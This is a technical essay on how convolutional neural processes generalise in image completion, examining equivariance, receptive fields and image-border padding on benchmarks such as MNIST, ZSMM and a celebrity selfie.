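In a more realistic test, Gordon and colleagues trained ConvCNPXL on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with one centred face in each, and then used it to complete the group selfie that Ellen DeGeneres posted from the 2014 Oscars. The training images measured 218 × 178 pixels and the selfie 337 × 599. They described the result as "qualitatively reasonable" with 5% of the selfie's pixels known.

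The comparison with the AttnCNP had to use smaller images because of that model's memory use. Both models trained on 32 × 32 faces and completed a 146 × 259 version of the selfie from 20% of its pixels. The ConvCNP's completion looked better than the AttnCNP's, but worse than its completion of the full-size selfie, even though a larger share of the pixels was known. *Conditional NPF* repeats the exercise with a network trained on 128 × 128 faces and shows the result next to simple (bilinear) interpolation. It concludes that the network generalises "reasonably well".

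Unlike ZSMM, the selfie has a detailed background, faces at different scales and people who partly hide one another. However, it is a single photograph, and the researchers judged the result by eye, without a score. It also doesn't show whether the network completes whole objects, since skin, hair and the edges of faces can be filled in from nearby pixels, much like pen strokes.

The size of the photograph may partly explain why ConvCNPXL did well here after doing worse on two digits. On the 56-pixel canvas, every pixel's receptive field extends past all four edges, whereas in the selfie about half of the pixels are too far from any edge for the padding to affect them. If edges hurt the larger network's performance, they should hurt it less in a large photograph.

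### The ConvNP

The ConvCNP predicts each pixel separately, so it can't produce two different but coherent completions of the same digit. The ConvNP (convolutional neural process) of Foong and colleagues adds a random step to make this possible.

First, a ConvCNP outputs the mean and standard deviation of 128 hidden numbers at every pixel. The model draws a random value for each of these numbers, and a second CNN, the decoder, turns the resulting grid $z$ into an image. The random draws are independent, but the decoder combines neighbouring ones, so nearby pixels in the finished image fit together. Another draw gives another completion. The probability of the true image is an average over all possible draws:

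$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\ \mu_i(z),\ \sigma^2(z)\big)\Big].$$

The product runs over the pixels, $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, and $\sigma$ has no index because the MNIST and ZSMM models use one noise level per image.

Foong and colleagues estimate this average from $L$ random draws and train the network to maximise the logarithm of the estimate:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{ML}} = \log \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(y \mid z_l).$$

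Training used 16 draws and testing used 128. The estimate is too low on average, so the published scores are lower bounds. If a few rare draws match the true image very well, a small sample will usually miss them.

The older, variational way to train such models draws $z$ from a distribution computed using the complete image. Its objective rewards the model for reproducing that image and penalises the difference between this distribution and the one computed from the known pixels alone. In the ConvNP, $z$ contains 128 numbers for each pixel, or 131,072 for a 32 × 32 training image, whereas the attentive neural process (ANP), the corresponding model with attention, has only 128 random numbers in total. Foong and colleagues argue that the older objective is particularly harmful when $z$ is as large as in the ConvNP, because the model uses capacity to make the two distributions of $z$ consistent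 instead of to predict the image.

They trained each combination of model and objective five times.

| Model | Objective | MNIST | ZSMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNP | Maximum likelihood | 2.11 ± 0.01 | 4.58 ± 0.04 |
| ConvNP | Variational | 0.99 ± 0.42 | 0.14 ± 0.00 |
| ANP | Maximum likelihood | 1.66 ± 0.03 | −10.8 ± 1.99 |
| ANP | Variational | 1.64 ± 0.03 | −6.45 ± 0.99 |

The ConvNP scores higher than the ANP on ZSMM under both training objectives. In the sample images, it also draws two digits on the larger canvas, while the ANP attempts only one, regardless of which pixels are given. But the ConvNP's score falls from 4.58 to 0.14 when only the training objective changes, so equivariance is not sufficient for a good score.

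*Latent NPFs*, another chapter of the tutorial, rates the maximum-likelihood objective as usually better than the variational one. The ANP's ZSMM scores are an exception, although neither objective gives a good score.

Because all four numbers are lower bounds, the differences between them are uncertain. In tests on one-dimensional curves, Foong and colleagues found that the bound for a variationally trained ConvNP was very loose, so that model's true score may be higher than 0.14. They also found that the variationally trained ANP had stopped using its random numbers, which makes its score exact. If the same happened on images, −6.45 is close to the ANP's true score and the ConvNP did better. The ANP's −10.8 could be further from its true score, but judging by the images, the model almost certainly failed.

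The 4.58 is hard to interpret as an average per pixel. With one noise level per image, it would require a typical error of about 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of the original scans. No model could predict hidden handwriting that precisely. Foong and colleagues may have divided the total by the 1,024 pixels of a training image instead of the 3,136 of a test image. The score per test pixel would then be 1.50, with a more believable typical error of 0.05. Correcting the divisor would shrink every ZSMM score in the table by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

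The one-dimensional tests also separate the effect of position from the effect of number more clearly than ZSMM does. Foong and colleagues trained the ConvNP and the ANP on random curves between −2 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 6. For one common family of curves, the ConvNP scored −0.58 in both intervals, while the ANP fell from −0.73 to −1.39. Changing position therefore harms the ANP but not the ConvNP when the number of objects stays the same.

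A notebook from the same tutorial, *Attentive Latent Neural Process (AttnLNP)*, reports a poor result for attention on two digits, but this is weak evidence about generalisation because the model tested on two digits had not learned its training task properly. The notebook's summed log-likelihood is 2,508 on MNIST but −6,000 on ZSMM, compared with 1,253 on ZSMM in the ConvCNP notebook. The training log shows that the saved ZSMM model came from the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) and scored about −1,575 even on held-out images with one digit.

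### Evidence from beyond the stroke

The ConvNP's success is harder to attribute to strokes alone, because its receptive field is 83 pixels wide, wider than the test canvas. Its first filter has width 11, and 36 layers of width 3 follow, 18 before the random step and 18 after it. Unlike ConvCNPXL, the ConvNP was trained on shifted digits, which may be why a wide receptive field harmed it less.

Half of the ConvNP's hidden channels also have no spatial limit. Foong and colleagues replace the values in 64 of the 128 channels with their average over the whole image, because they found this made the samples more coherent. Apart from edge effects, the average stays the same when a digit moves, so it is compatible with equivariance, but it changes when there are more digits. Each average covers 1,024 pixels and one digit in training, but 3,136 pixels and two digits in the test, so each digit's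 contribution shrinks to about a third and is mixed with the other's. If these channels encode which digit is present, a test image with a 3 and a 7 gives the decoder a faint blend of the two, which never occurred in training.

The ConvNP still drew two digits. Either its decoder can handle unfamiliar averages, or it relies mainly on the 64 channels that remain local. Replacing the averages at test time with those from a one-digit image would help distinguish these explanations. If the completions hardly changed, the decoder would be relying mostly on local information, as the smaller ConvCNP must.

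## Why equivariance can extend to more objects, and when it cannot

No shift turns an image with one digit into an image with two, so equivariance alone doesn't explain why the ConvCNP can complete both. The usual explanation adds locality. If each predicted pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and the patches of a two-digit image look like patches from training, the network can complete the new image one patch at a time. Bruinsma's doctoral thesis, *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2022), and *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) prove a theorem based on this idea. ZSMM only partly meets the theorem's conditions, and some networks that violate them can still complete two digits.

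### Stationary data and equivariant predictors

The ideal predictor outputs the correct probability distribution over the hidden pixels given any set of known pixels. It is translation equivariant if and only if the process that generates the images is stationary.

One half of this follows from the formula for conditional probability. With $y_c$ for the known values and $y_t$ for the values to predict,

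$$p(y_t \mid y_c) = \frac{p(y_t, y_c)}{p(y_c)}.$$

If the process is stationary, moving all the pixel locations by the same amount changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the prediction moves along with the known pixels. Foong and colleagues proved this half, and Bruinsma added the converse, which uses an image with no known pixels. Shifting an empty set of known pixels changes nothing, so an equivariant predictor's output for it must stay the same under every shift. With nothing known, the ideal prediction is the process itself, which must therefore be stationary. (Any noise in the observations also has to behave the same way everywhere.)

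This is a good reason to build equivariance into a model of stationary data. Bruinsma points out that a model without it does not rule out the data behaving wildly just beyond the training range. But the result is only about shifts. For example, if a process places exactly one digit at a uniformly random position on a canvas whose opposite edges join up, it is stationary but never produces two digits.

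### From a small window to a large one

The theorem measures how much two predictions differ by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For densities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big].$$

The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. If $p$ is the correct distribution, the divergence equals the average log-likelihood a model loses by predicting $q$ instead, so it has the same units as the scores for image completion.

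Ashman and colleagues state the theorem in one dimension to keep the notation simple. Take two translation-equivariant predictors, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, for example the ideal predictor and a trained network. Both have receptive field $R$, so a known point more than $R/2$ away from a target has no effect on the prediction there. The predicted values also depend on one another only within that distance. Write $P_x\pi(D)$ for the prediction at target points $x$ from known data $D$, and fix a maximum number of target points. Suppose that

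$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_x\pi_1(D)\,\|\,P_x\pi_2(D)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

for all data and all targets inside a window of length $2R$. Then for all data and targets inside an interval of any length $M$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_x\pi_1(D)\,\|\,P_x\pi_2(D)\big] \le \lceil 2M/R \rceil\,\varepsilon,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. On an interval of length $M = 10R$, five times as long as the window, the predictors differ by at most $20\varepsilon$.

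The proof for this case cuts the interval into 20 pieces of length $R/2$. The chain rule of probability splits the total divergence into 20 terms, one for each piece, and each term measures the disagreement about that piece given the values in all earlier ones. Because predicted values depend on one another only within $R/2$, only the piece just before matters, and the term is at most the divergence for these two neighbouring pieces taken together. Known points affect the two pieces only from within $R/2$, so all the relevant points lie in these two pieces and one more on each side, a total length of $2R$. Equivariance allows these four pieces to be shifted back into the original window, where the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$. Each of the 20 terms is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and the total is at most $20\varepsilon$.

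Locality therefore lets us split the problem into pieces, which we can then shift into the region covered in training by using equivariance. On this basis, Bruinsma recommends training windows at least twice as long as the receptive field.

The same reasoning gives a stronger result for the ConvCNP, which predicts each pixel separately and is scored by the average over pixels. Each target falls into a single piece, so the other pieces add nothing to the bound, which stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the canvas is. If the network is within $\varepsilon$ of the best local prediction for every possible patch, its average loss per pixel on a larger canvas is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$.

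The condition "every possible patch" is hard to meet, because training controls only the average error. A network can predict a rare kind of patch badly with almost no effect on its training score, and such patches may be common in the test. Foong and colleagues proved that a model with unlimited data and capacity recovers the ideal predictor by maximising the expected log-likelihood, but they note that in practice one can expect reasonable predictions only within the ranges that occur in training.

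The condition on how values depend on one another is also stricter than it looks. If you toss four coins in a row and record the number of heads in each adjacent pair, you get three values. The first and third share no coin, so they are independent. Suppose the second value is 1, so exactly one of the two middle coins shows heads. If the first value is 2, the second coin shows heads, so the third shows tails and the third value can't be 2. Once the second value is known, the first therefore gives information about the third, even though each value is computed from only two coins. In real images, dependence usually fades with distance instead of stopping at a fixed point. Bruinsma suggests a definition of the receptive field that allows for this decay but leaves it to future work.

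Digits don't satisfy the condition for a 15-pixel receptive field either, since the top of a digit gives a lot of information about its bottom, up to 20 pixels away. The theorem's argument therefore covers strokes but not whole digits, and the smaller ConvCNP should be compared with the best predictor restricted to 15-pixel patches rather than with the ideal predictor.

### The rule that there is only one digit

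The centred digits of the 2019 training set are not stationary, so their ideal predictor is not equivariant, because it would keep the edges of the canvas black in every image. An exactly equivariant network can't represent that predictor, so it loses some accuracy on centred digits. This restriction is useful because shifting a training image would shift the network's output and leave its score unchanged. Apart from edge effects, the network therefore learns the same thing from centred digits as it would from scattered ones.

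Equivariance does not stop a network from learning the rule that each image contains one digit. This rule holds for every training image, wherever the digit is and however large the canvas, so an ideal learner with a wide receptive field should use it. If the known pixels show a 7 on the left, the learner should predict black on the right, even where no pixels are known. This prediction is wrong in a two-digit image, and shifting the image does not correct it.

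If the known pixels include ink from both digits, training doesn't determine the prediction. The formula for conditional probability divides by $p(y_c)$, which is zero for known values that no one-digit image can produce. Foong and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of the ideal predictor. A learner could complete both digits, one of them or neither, and its training score would be the same. ZSMM consists mostly of these cases. For example, when a quarter of the pixels are known, about 37 of each digit's roughly 150 inked pixels are visible.

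A narrow receptive field helps because it prevents the network from learning the rule that each image contains only one digit. If two digits are far apart, a 15-pixel patch on one contains no part of the other. The network therefore makes the same prediction as it would if the digit were alone, a case it saw many times in training.

For a network this local, the number of digits matters mainly through their density. Two digits on a canvas of twice the area contain almost the same mix of patches as one digit on the original canvas. On the fixed canvas of the 2019 ZSMM, the share of inked pixels doubles from about 5% to about 10%. In a patch with no known pixels, the network can do no better than predict the share it learned, which is now too low. Treating the pixel as simply black or white, the loss is

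$$0.1 \log\frac{0.10}{0.05} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.02,$$

which is tiny next to the differences between the models' ZSMM scores. Known pixels nearby make the base rate matter even less.

The argument about ideal learners is sound, but there is little evidence that the one-digit rule is what hurts real networks. Gordon and colleagues suggest that ConvCNPXL did worse on ZSMM because it had learned that digits are centred. They also found that circular padding helped networks with large receptive fields. Circular padding changes how image borders are handled but leaves exactly one digit in every training image, so it should have helped much less if the one-digit rule were the main problem.

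### Digits that are close together

When 13 or fewer empty pixels separate two digits, some of the smaller ConvCNP's patches can include ink from both. These patches never occurred in training, so the network's accuracy on one-digit images doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate on them.

Such patches appear in nearly every ZSMM image, but each image has few of them. If the digits are 20-pixel boxes placed at random without overlap, at least one 15-pixel patch touches both boxes in about 96% of pairs. A patch touches both boxes only if its centre is within 7 pixels of each, which is true of about 200 of the 3,136 pixels on average, or 6%. Most digits don't fill their boxes, so the share of patches with ink from both digits is lower. On a 112-pixel canvas, the 6% would fall to about 0.3%.

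A high average score on ZSMM therefore doesn't require good predictions between close digits. The network may still predict well there, because some of these patches resemble ones from training. A 0 has two roughly parallel strokes with black between them, much like the facing sides of two neighbouring digits. The resemblance could also cause errors. In training, two strokes in the same patch always belonged to the same digit and often joined up nearby, so the network might draw a connection between two digits where few pixels are known. That mistake would barely change an average over the whole image, but it would be easy to find by scoring only the pixels between the digits.

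### Networks with a wide receptive field

If locality were necessary, networks with wide receptive fields should all fail on two digits. They don't.

| Network | Receptive field $R$ | Training window the theorem requires, $2R$ | Actual training canvas | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvCNP | 15 | 30 | 56 | Completes both accurately |
| ConvCNPXL | 129 | 258 | 56 | Clearly worse |
| ConvCNP in the later notebook | 91 | 182 | 32 | Completes both if many pixels are known |
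| ConvNP | 83, plus averages over the whole image | None is large enough | 32 | Draws both |

Only the smallest network trained on a large enough canvas. The ConvNP is the clearest exception, because its image-wide averages leave it without a finite receptive field. The theorem's conditions are thus sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. (ConvCNPXL, the one wide network that did clearly worse, was also the only one trained on centred digits.)

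Equivariance is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for generalising to more objects. A network with separate weights for every position could in principle compute the same completions, but it would have to learn them at each position. A predictor that always draws exactly one digit can be perfectly equivariant, but it would fail on images that need several.

One possible explanation for the ConvNP's success is that the network is more local in practice than its architecture requires, as Luo and colleagues found for other convolutional networks.

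The small training canvas may also matter. A 20-pixel digit near the middle of a 32-pixel canvas leaves margins of 4 to 8 pixels, so the training images never have room for a second digit. They therefore fit both the rule "one digit per image" and the rule "no 32-pixel square contains two whole digits". A ZSMM image with 20-pixel digits breaks only the first rule, because two 20-pixel boxes side by side take up 40 pixels.

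A third possibility is that the network has little use for long-range rules because most pixels have known pixels nearby. Foong and colleagues varied the share of known pixels in training. Averaged over those shares and ignoring edges, fewer than 1% of pixels have no known pixel in the 15 × 15 square around them. The one-digit rule is most useful for those pixels. For the rest, nearby ink or black is usually enough to predict the pixel, so the network gains little from using more distant ones.

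Experiments could separate these explanations. Changing the known pixels of one digit and measuring the change in the other's completion would show how local the trained ConvNP is. If the small canvas explains the success, training on single digits scattered over a much larger canvas should reduce performance on two digits, because the network would see many examples of empty space where a second digit could have fitted. If the third explanation is right, training with very few known pixels should also reduce performance on two digits, because it would make the one-digit rule more useful.

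Counting the digits that the ConvNP draws on the 56-pixel canvas when given no known pixels would also help show what it has learned. A model that had learned "one digit per image" should draw one, while one that had learned only local rules might draw several or a tangle of strokes. Foong and colleagues print samples of this kind but do not report a count.

Foong and colleagues' rainfall experiment supports the advice about training windows. They trained ConvNPs on square windows of daily rainfall maps of central Europe, then drew samples for the entire region, a grid of 61 × 201 points. The network trained on 28 × 28 windows produced samples with blocky artefacts, which were less common after training on 40 × 40 windows. Twelve of the network's layers have filters of width 5, which gives a receptive field of at least 49 points, so the theorem would require windows at least 98 points wide.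 Foong and colleagues recommend a looser rule, that windows be about as large as the distance over which rainfall is related. The samples look reasonable even when the windows are much smaller than the theorem requires, but they improve as the windows grow.

Many other tests of spatial generalisation move the window without enlarging it. In Foong and colleagues' experiments with one-dimensional curves, for example, the training and test intervals have the same length. An equivariant network can pass such a test whatever its receptive field, so the results provide little evidence about generalisation to larger canvases or more objects.

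### Equivariance without convolution

Convolution is not the only way to build in equivariance. Ashman and colleagues did it for a transformer, a network that represents each data point as a list of numbers, called a token, and updates the tokens through repeated attention. In an ordinary transformer neural process, each token includes the coordinates of its point. In the equivariant version, a known point's token initially includes only its value, and locations enter through the differences between them. The weight that point $n$ gives to point $m$ is

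$$\alpha_{nm} = \frac{\exp \rho(s_{nm},\, x_n - x_m)}{\sum_k \exp \rho(s_{nk},\, x_n - x_k)},$$

where $s_{nm}$ is the usual similarity between the two tokens and $\rho$ is a small learned network. Shifting all the points leaves every difference unchanged, and so every weight. A convolution also uses weights that depend on the offset between two positions, but its weights are the same for every image and stop at the edge of the filter. The attention weights also depend on the content of the tokens and can reach any distance. Relative positional encodings, which many language models use, are a special case of this mechanism for regularly spaced positions.

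On one-dimensional curves, moving the test interval by one unit lowered the ordinary transformer's score from −0.48 to −0.57, while the equivariant transformer's stayed at −0.47 and the ConvCNP's at −0.46. The simpler CNP's score fell from −0.69 to −1.08.

For images, Ashman and colleagues placed each 28-pixel MNIST scan at a random position on a 56-pixel canvas, in both training and testing. To save memory, the transformers passed information through 64 or 128 extra summary tokens. The table gives the average log-likelihood on these digits and on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, shifted in the same way.

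| Model | Equivariant | Shifted digits | Shifted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | No | 0.64 ± 0.00 | 0.72 ± 0.00 |
| ConvCNP | Yes | 1.20 ± 0.02 | 1.44 ± 0.02 |
| Transformer, 64 summary tokens | No | 1.14 ± 0.02 | 1.43 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer, 128 summary tokens | No | 1.14 ± 0.02 | 1.46 ± 0.02 |
| Equivariant transformer, 64 summary tokens | Yes | 1.18 ± 0.03 | 1.50 ± 0.02 |
| Equivariant transformer, 128 summary tokens | Yes | 1.25 ± 0.03 | 1.51 ± 0.02 |

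Built-in equivariance helps modestly even here, where training covers all the positions and a model could learn to handle them from the data. With 64 summary tokens, though, the difference on digits is about as large as the uncertainty. The ordinary transformer does nearly as well as the ConvCNP, which fits the view that the AttnCNP failed on ZSMM largely because the positions were new, not because attention can't complete displaced digits.

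An equivariant transformer can still react badly when its data form two groups. Each summary token has a location of its own, which starts from a weighted average of the locations of the known points. If the weights are equal and the known points form two distant clusters, Ashman and colleagues point out, the summary tokens start in the empty space between them. They tested this on curves with known points in two separate intervals. A version with equal weights and fixed locations scored −0.76, compared with −0.67 for the full model, which can adjust the locations. With evenly spread points the two scored −0.46 and −0.44. Both versions are equivariant, so the property did not determine how well they handled two groups. (Both also did worse on two groups than on evenly spread points, but the two groups cover a wider range, which may account for some of the drop.)

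The theorem does not apply to these transformers, because their attention spans the whole image. Ashman and colleagues mention that restricting attention to a sliding window would give a finite receptive field, but they did not do so. Their models can therefore learn the one-digit rule. Their training images also favour that rule more than the ConvNP's 32-pixel images did, because a 56-pixel canvas with a digit in one corner has room for another.

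They did not test the models on two digits. That test would be cleaner than either version of ZSMM, because the canvas size and all the digit positions would be familiar from training, and only the number of digits and their spacing would be new. Adding a sliding-window version of the same transformer would then show directly how much locality contributes.

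## How image borders reveal position

Zero padding surrounds an image with zeros that a network can learn to recognise, so the network's output at a pixel can depend on the pixel's distance from the edge. This dependence on position is the leading explanation for ConvCNPXL's lower score on images with two digits.

### How zeros mark the edge

For example, a network might receive a row of nine black pixels, each with the value 0. Every layer has the filter (1, 1, 1) and a bias of 1, which is a constant the layer adds to every output. Each output is therefore the sum of three neighbouring values plus 1, with zeros in place of the missing values at the two ends.

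| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Layer 2 | 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 3 |
| Layer 3 | 8 12 13 13 13 13 13 12 8 |
| Layer 4 | 21 34 39 40 40 40 39 34 21 |

The padded zeros are the same as black pixels, so the first layer outputs a uniform row of ones, which come from its bias. The second layer pads this row with zeros, so its two end values are lower than the rest. Each later layer mixes the altered values with their neighbours and carries the difference one pixel further inward. By the fourth layer, the value 21 occurs only at the edge, 34 one pixel in and 39 two pixels in, so a later layer can use these values to measure distance from the edge.

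A black row looks the same after any shift, so an equivariant network would have to give the same output at every position. With circular padding, the four layers output 1, 4, 13 and 40 respectively at every position. Trained networks have more complicated filters, but padding can still affect an output only if that output's receptive field crosses the edge of the image.

Zero padding can reveal position even without a bias, because some responses fall outside the image. Kayhan counts the outputs each pixel contributes to. With a filter of width 3, an inner pixel contributes to three outputs but an end pixel to only two, since the third would lie beyond the row. The filter (0, 0, 1), for example, copies every pixel one place to the left, which deletes the leftmost pixel and keeps the rightmost. If a global maximum follows, a white pixel gives 0 at the left end and 1 at the right end. A single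 convolutional layer can use this effect to distinguish identical patches in opposite corners.

The ConvCNP also pads its mask of known pixels with zeros, so the area beyond the edge looks like a region of hidden pixels. Hidden pixels occur throughout the image, but a long straight line with no known pixels beyond it is unlikely to arise by chance.

### Centred digits and the receptive field

In the 2019 training images, 14 black pixels separate the digit's scan from each edge. The smaller ConvCNP's receptive field extends 7 pixels in each direction, so padding can't affect any prediction inside the scan. ConvCNPXL's receptive field extends 64 pixels, more than the width of the canvas, so padding can affect every prediction. ConvCNPXL can therefore learn that ink appears at certain distances from the edges, which would improve its predictions for centred digits and worsen them for digits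 elsewhere.

Padding can affect even the smaller network's predictions within 7 pixels of the canvas edge. This frame covers 44% of the canvas and is black in every training image. If the test digits are 20-pixel boxes placed at random without overlap, about three quarters of them reach into the frame. The network could have learned to predict black there, but its high ZSMM score suggests that it mostly did not. Learning this would have barely improved its training predictions, because the known pixels in the frame were all black and were usually enough to predict correctly.

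Gordon and colleagues tested the role of padding by training networks with a range of receptive fields and either zero or circular padding, six times each. With zero padding, the ZSMM score fell as the receptive field grew, but circular padding largely prevented this. They hypothesise that a network can learn position-dependent behaviour if its receptive field reaches the padding and the padded values differ clearly from the layer's real inputs. Circular padding uses values copied from the opposite edge, which would be harder to distinguish from real inputs. They tried circular padding only on ZSMM and warn that it "could result in other issues".

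The hypothesis fits the results well, but circular padding changes more than the border. It has the same effect as tiling the plane with copies of the image, so each training digit is surrounded by copies of itself, 56 pixels apart. A receptive field of 129 pixels can cover several of these copies, so the network no longer trains on one digit in empty space. Circular padding may therefore also help by hiding the rule that each image contains only one digit. This possibility weakens the sweep as evidence against the importance of that rule.

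Testing intermediate receptive fields could separate the two effects. At widths from 39 to 73 pixels, padding can affect predictions inside a centred digit's 20-pixel box, but the copies are too far away to affect them. If circular padding improved scores on the digits themselves at these widths, the border would be the more likely cause.

Foong and colleagues acknowledge that zero padding breaks exact equivariance but write that in practice this is "not an issue". Their footnote cites the appendix in which Gordon and colleagues report the falling scores. The two statements are compatible. The ConvNP drew two digits even though its receptive field is 83 pixels wide, so padding didn't prevent it from generalising. Padding may still have lowered its score, but testing that would require a comparison with another kind of padding.

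The one-dimensional experiments of Foong and colleagues can't settle the question either. Their network uses a grid that extends 1 unit beyond the first and last data points. When the test data lie outside the training interval, the grid and its padded ends move with them. The points stay about as far from the padding as in training, so even a network that relied on those distances would pass the test.

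### Position information in trained networks

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained only to classify photographs also encode position. They froze the weights of two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small extra layer on their feature maps. This layer had to produce the same image for every photograph, a gradient that brightens steadily from left to right. A photograph's content barely helps with this task, so good results mean that the feature maps contain information about position.

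On new photographs, the output's correlation with the ramp was 0.74 when the extra layer received feature maps from VGG-16, 0.93 when it received them from ResNet-152, and 0.01 when it received the photographs directly. On completely black images, the correlation was 0.75 with VGG-16 and 0.99 with ResNet-152. A black image has no content that could indicate position, so the information must come from how the network handles the edges, as in the nine-pixel row.

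Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. However, the network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it may have disrupted the features in other ways. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by training a five-layer network separately with each kind of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, 0.21 with reflection padding (which mirrors the pixels near the edge) and 0.20 with none.

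Circular padding treats all positions alike, yet it still reveals some information about position. Islam and colleagues suggest that this is because opposite edges of a photograph often don't match, so joining them creates an abrupt change that marks the border. MNIST canvases are usually black at both edges, so joining them creates no such change. Circular padding should therefore hide position better in ZSMM than in a photograph such as the Oscars selfie.

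Border effects can also reach far into an image. Kayhan placed 56-pixel photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, surrounded the square with a black border up to 512 pixels wide, and trained networks to distinguish the two positions. A network with a 33-pixel receptive field succeeded only when the photographs were near the image's edge, but ResNet-18, whose receptive field is much larger, still succeeded with a 128-pixel border. Such networks usually receive 224-pixel images, in which no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so border effects could reach every part of the image.

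Networks also learn to use this information without being explicitly trained to. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) identifies filters that specialise in detecting padding, which make up at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks. Its experiments indicate that these filters shift the baseline probability of most classes. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information can survive global pooling because the network encodes it in the pattern of values across channels.

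*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that closely resembles the case of the centred digits. The experiment trained padded convolutional networks to output a map with a square at its centre, the point furthest from the edges, from inputs unrelated to that map. All of them learned a central pattern. ConvCNPXL could learn to favour the middle of the canvas in the same way.

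Padding may also cause a network to miss some objects in an image that contains several. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that padding can weaken the response to objects in certain areas, creating blind spots for small-object detectors. One cause is uneven zero padding, which designers can correct.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) found that trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, also use the image borders to position what they generate. The theory assumes equivariance, so Kamb and Ganguli had to extend it to cover zero padding.

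Some failures under a shift have causes other than padding. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) tests a small zero-padded classifier by moving photographs one pixel in each of eight directions. The predicted class stayed the same in 85% of cases, and the failures were concentrated among diagonal moves. The paper attributes them to padding and stride, but both convolutional layers have a stride of one, so stride can't be responsible. The test also fills the pixels left empty by each move with zeros, and a diagonal move empties both a row and a column. This loss of real pixels may explain some of the failures.

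### Remedies and their costs

Kayhan compared ways of handling borders on a task in which vertical position is a misleading clue. Each image has a red block and a green block, and the network must decide which is on the left. In training, the blocks are near the top whenever red is on the left and near the bottom whenever green is. One test set keeps this arrangement and another reverses it. The table combines the results with those of Islam and colleagues, who also measured accuracy on textures and on labelling every pixel of a street scene.

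| Padding | Correlation with the ramp | Blocks, same arrangement | Blocks, reversed | Street scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.41 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Circular | 0.30 | 73.7% | 73.7% | – | – |
| Reflection | 0.21 | – | – | 73.9% | 85.0% |
| None | 0.20 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
| Extra zeros (full convolution) | – | 89.7% | 89.7% | – | – |

Using no padding gives the lowest correlation with the ramp, yet the network without padding relied on position almost entirely in the block task. The results differ because the two tests depend on different effects. Without padding, a layer produces outputs only where its filter fits inside the input, so the outputs depend on real values alone and nothing artificial marks the edge. But pixels near the edge still contribute to fewer outputs, so a filter can drop an object on one side of the image. This is a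 serious problem when the label comes from a global maximum, but much less so when the network predicts each pixel separately.

Image completion without padding would therefore be exactly equivariant, but it needs a larger input. To predict all of a 56-pixel canvas, the smaller ConvCNP would need an input 70 pixels wide, and ConvCNPXL one 184 pixels wide, with nearly eleven times as many pixels as the canvas. The added margin should also contain black pixels revealed at the same rate as the rest, because a margin with no revealed pixels would mark the edge.

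A narrower margin may be enough in practice. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) studies a network that upscales images tile by tile. Cropping 5 pixels from the output's borders removed the visible seams between tiles. Padding that extends the image by linear prediction gave slightly better quality than zero padding, especially near the borders, but took moderately longer. With every kind of padding, the network learned to compensate for most of the additional error near the edge.

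Deleting the padding from an existing design can make a network perform much worse. When Islam and colleagues did this in 2020, a network's score for labelling the pixels of photographs fell from 23.1% to 12.3%. Their 2021 experiments suggest that lost resolution may explain much of such a drop. On small photographs pasted onto a larger black canvas, a network scored 64.1% with zero padding and 9.2% without. Enlarging the shrunken feature maps to their original size raised the score to 61.9%.

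Kayhan's preferred remedy is full convolution, which adds enough zeros for every weight of a filter to pass over every pixel, so no object can lose part of its response at the edge. It also helped when training data were scarce, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training photographs per class. Training a ResNet-50 took 15% longer with full convolution.

Full convolution suits image completion less well because zeros still mark the edge. Two such layers would turn the black row into 2 3 4 … 4 3 2. In 2020, Islam and colleagues also added padding to their small extra layer and applied it directly to photographs. The output's correlation with the ramp was 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two rings, which is full convolution for the layer's 3 × 3 filter.

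Circular padding needs no extra computation and works well on a black background, but it makes opposite edges adjacent. This is particularly unhelpful in the block task, since left and right have no fixed order on a circle. In ZSMM, digits at the left and right edges would appear side by side, and the network might join their strokes. Reflection padding avoids this and also keeps a black background uniform, but it creates a mirror image of a digit near the edge, so it isn't exactly equivariant.

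Hiding position can also remove useful information. In street scenes, where objects tend to appear at typical heights, zero padding outperformed reflection by 0.7 percentage points in the outermost 5% of the image, though by only 0.1 points overall. For textures, where position mostly doesn't matter, reflection did better by 3.3 points. Gordon and colleagues included ConvCNPXL partly because perfect equivariance might hurt performance on datasets with one centred object. It scored higher than the smaller network on house numbers (3.97 to 3.89) and small pictures of faces (3.39 to 3.22), but it also has more parameters, so the borders may not explain the improvement.

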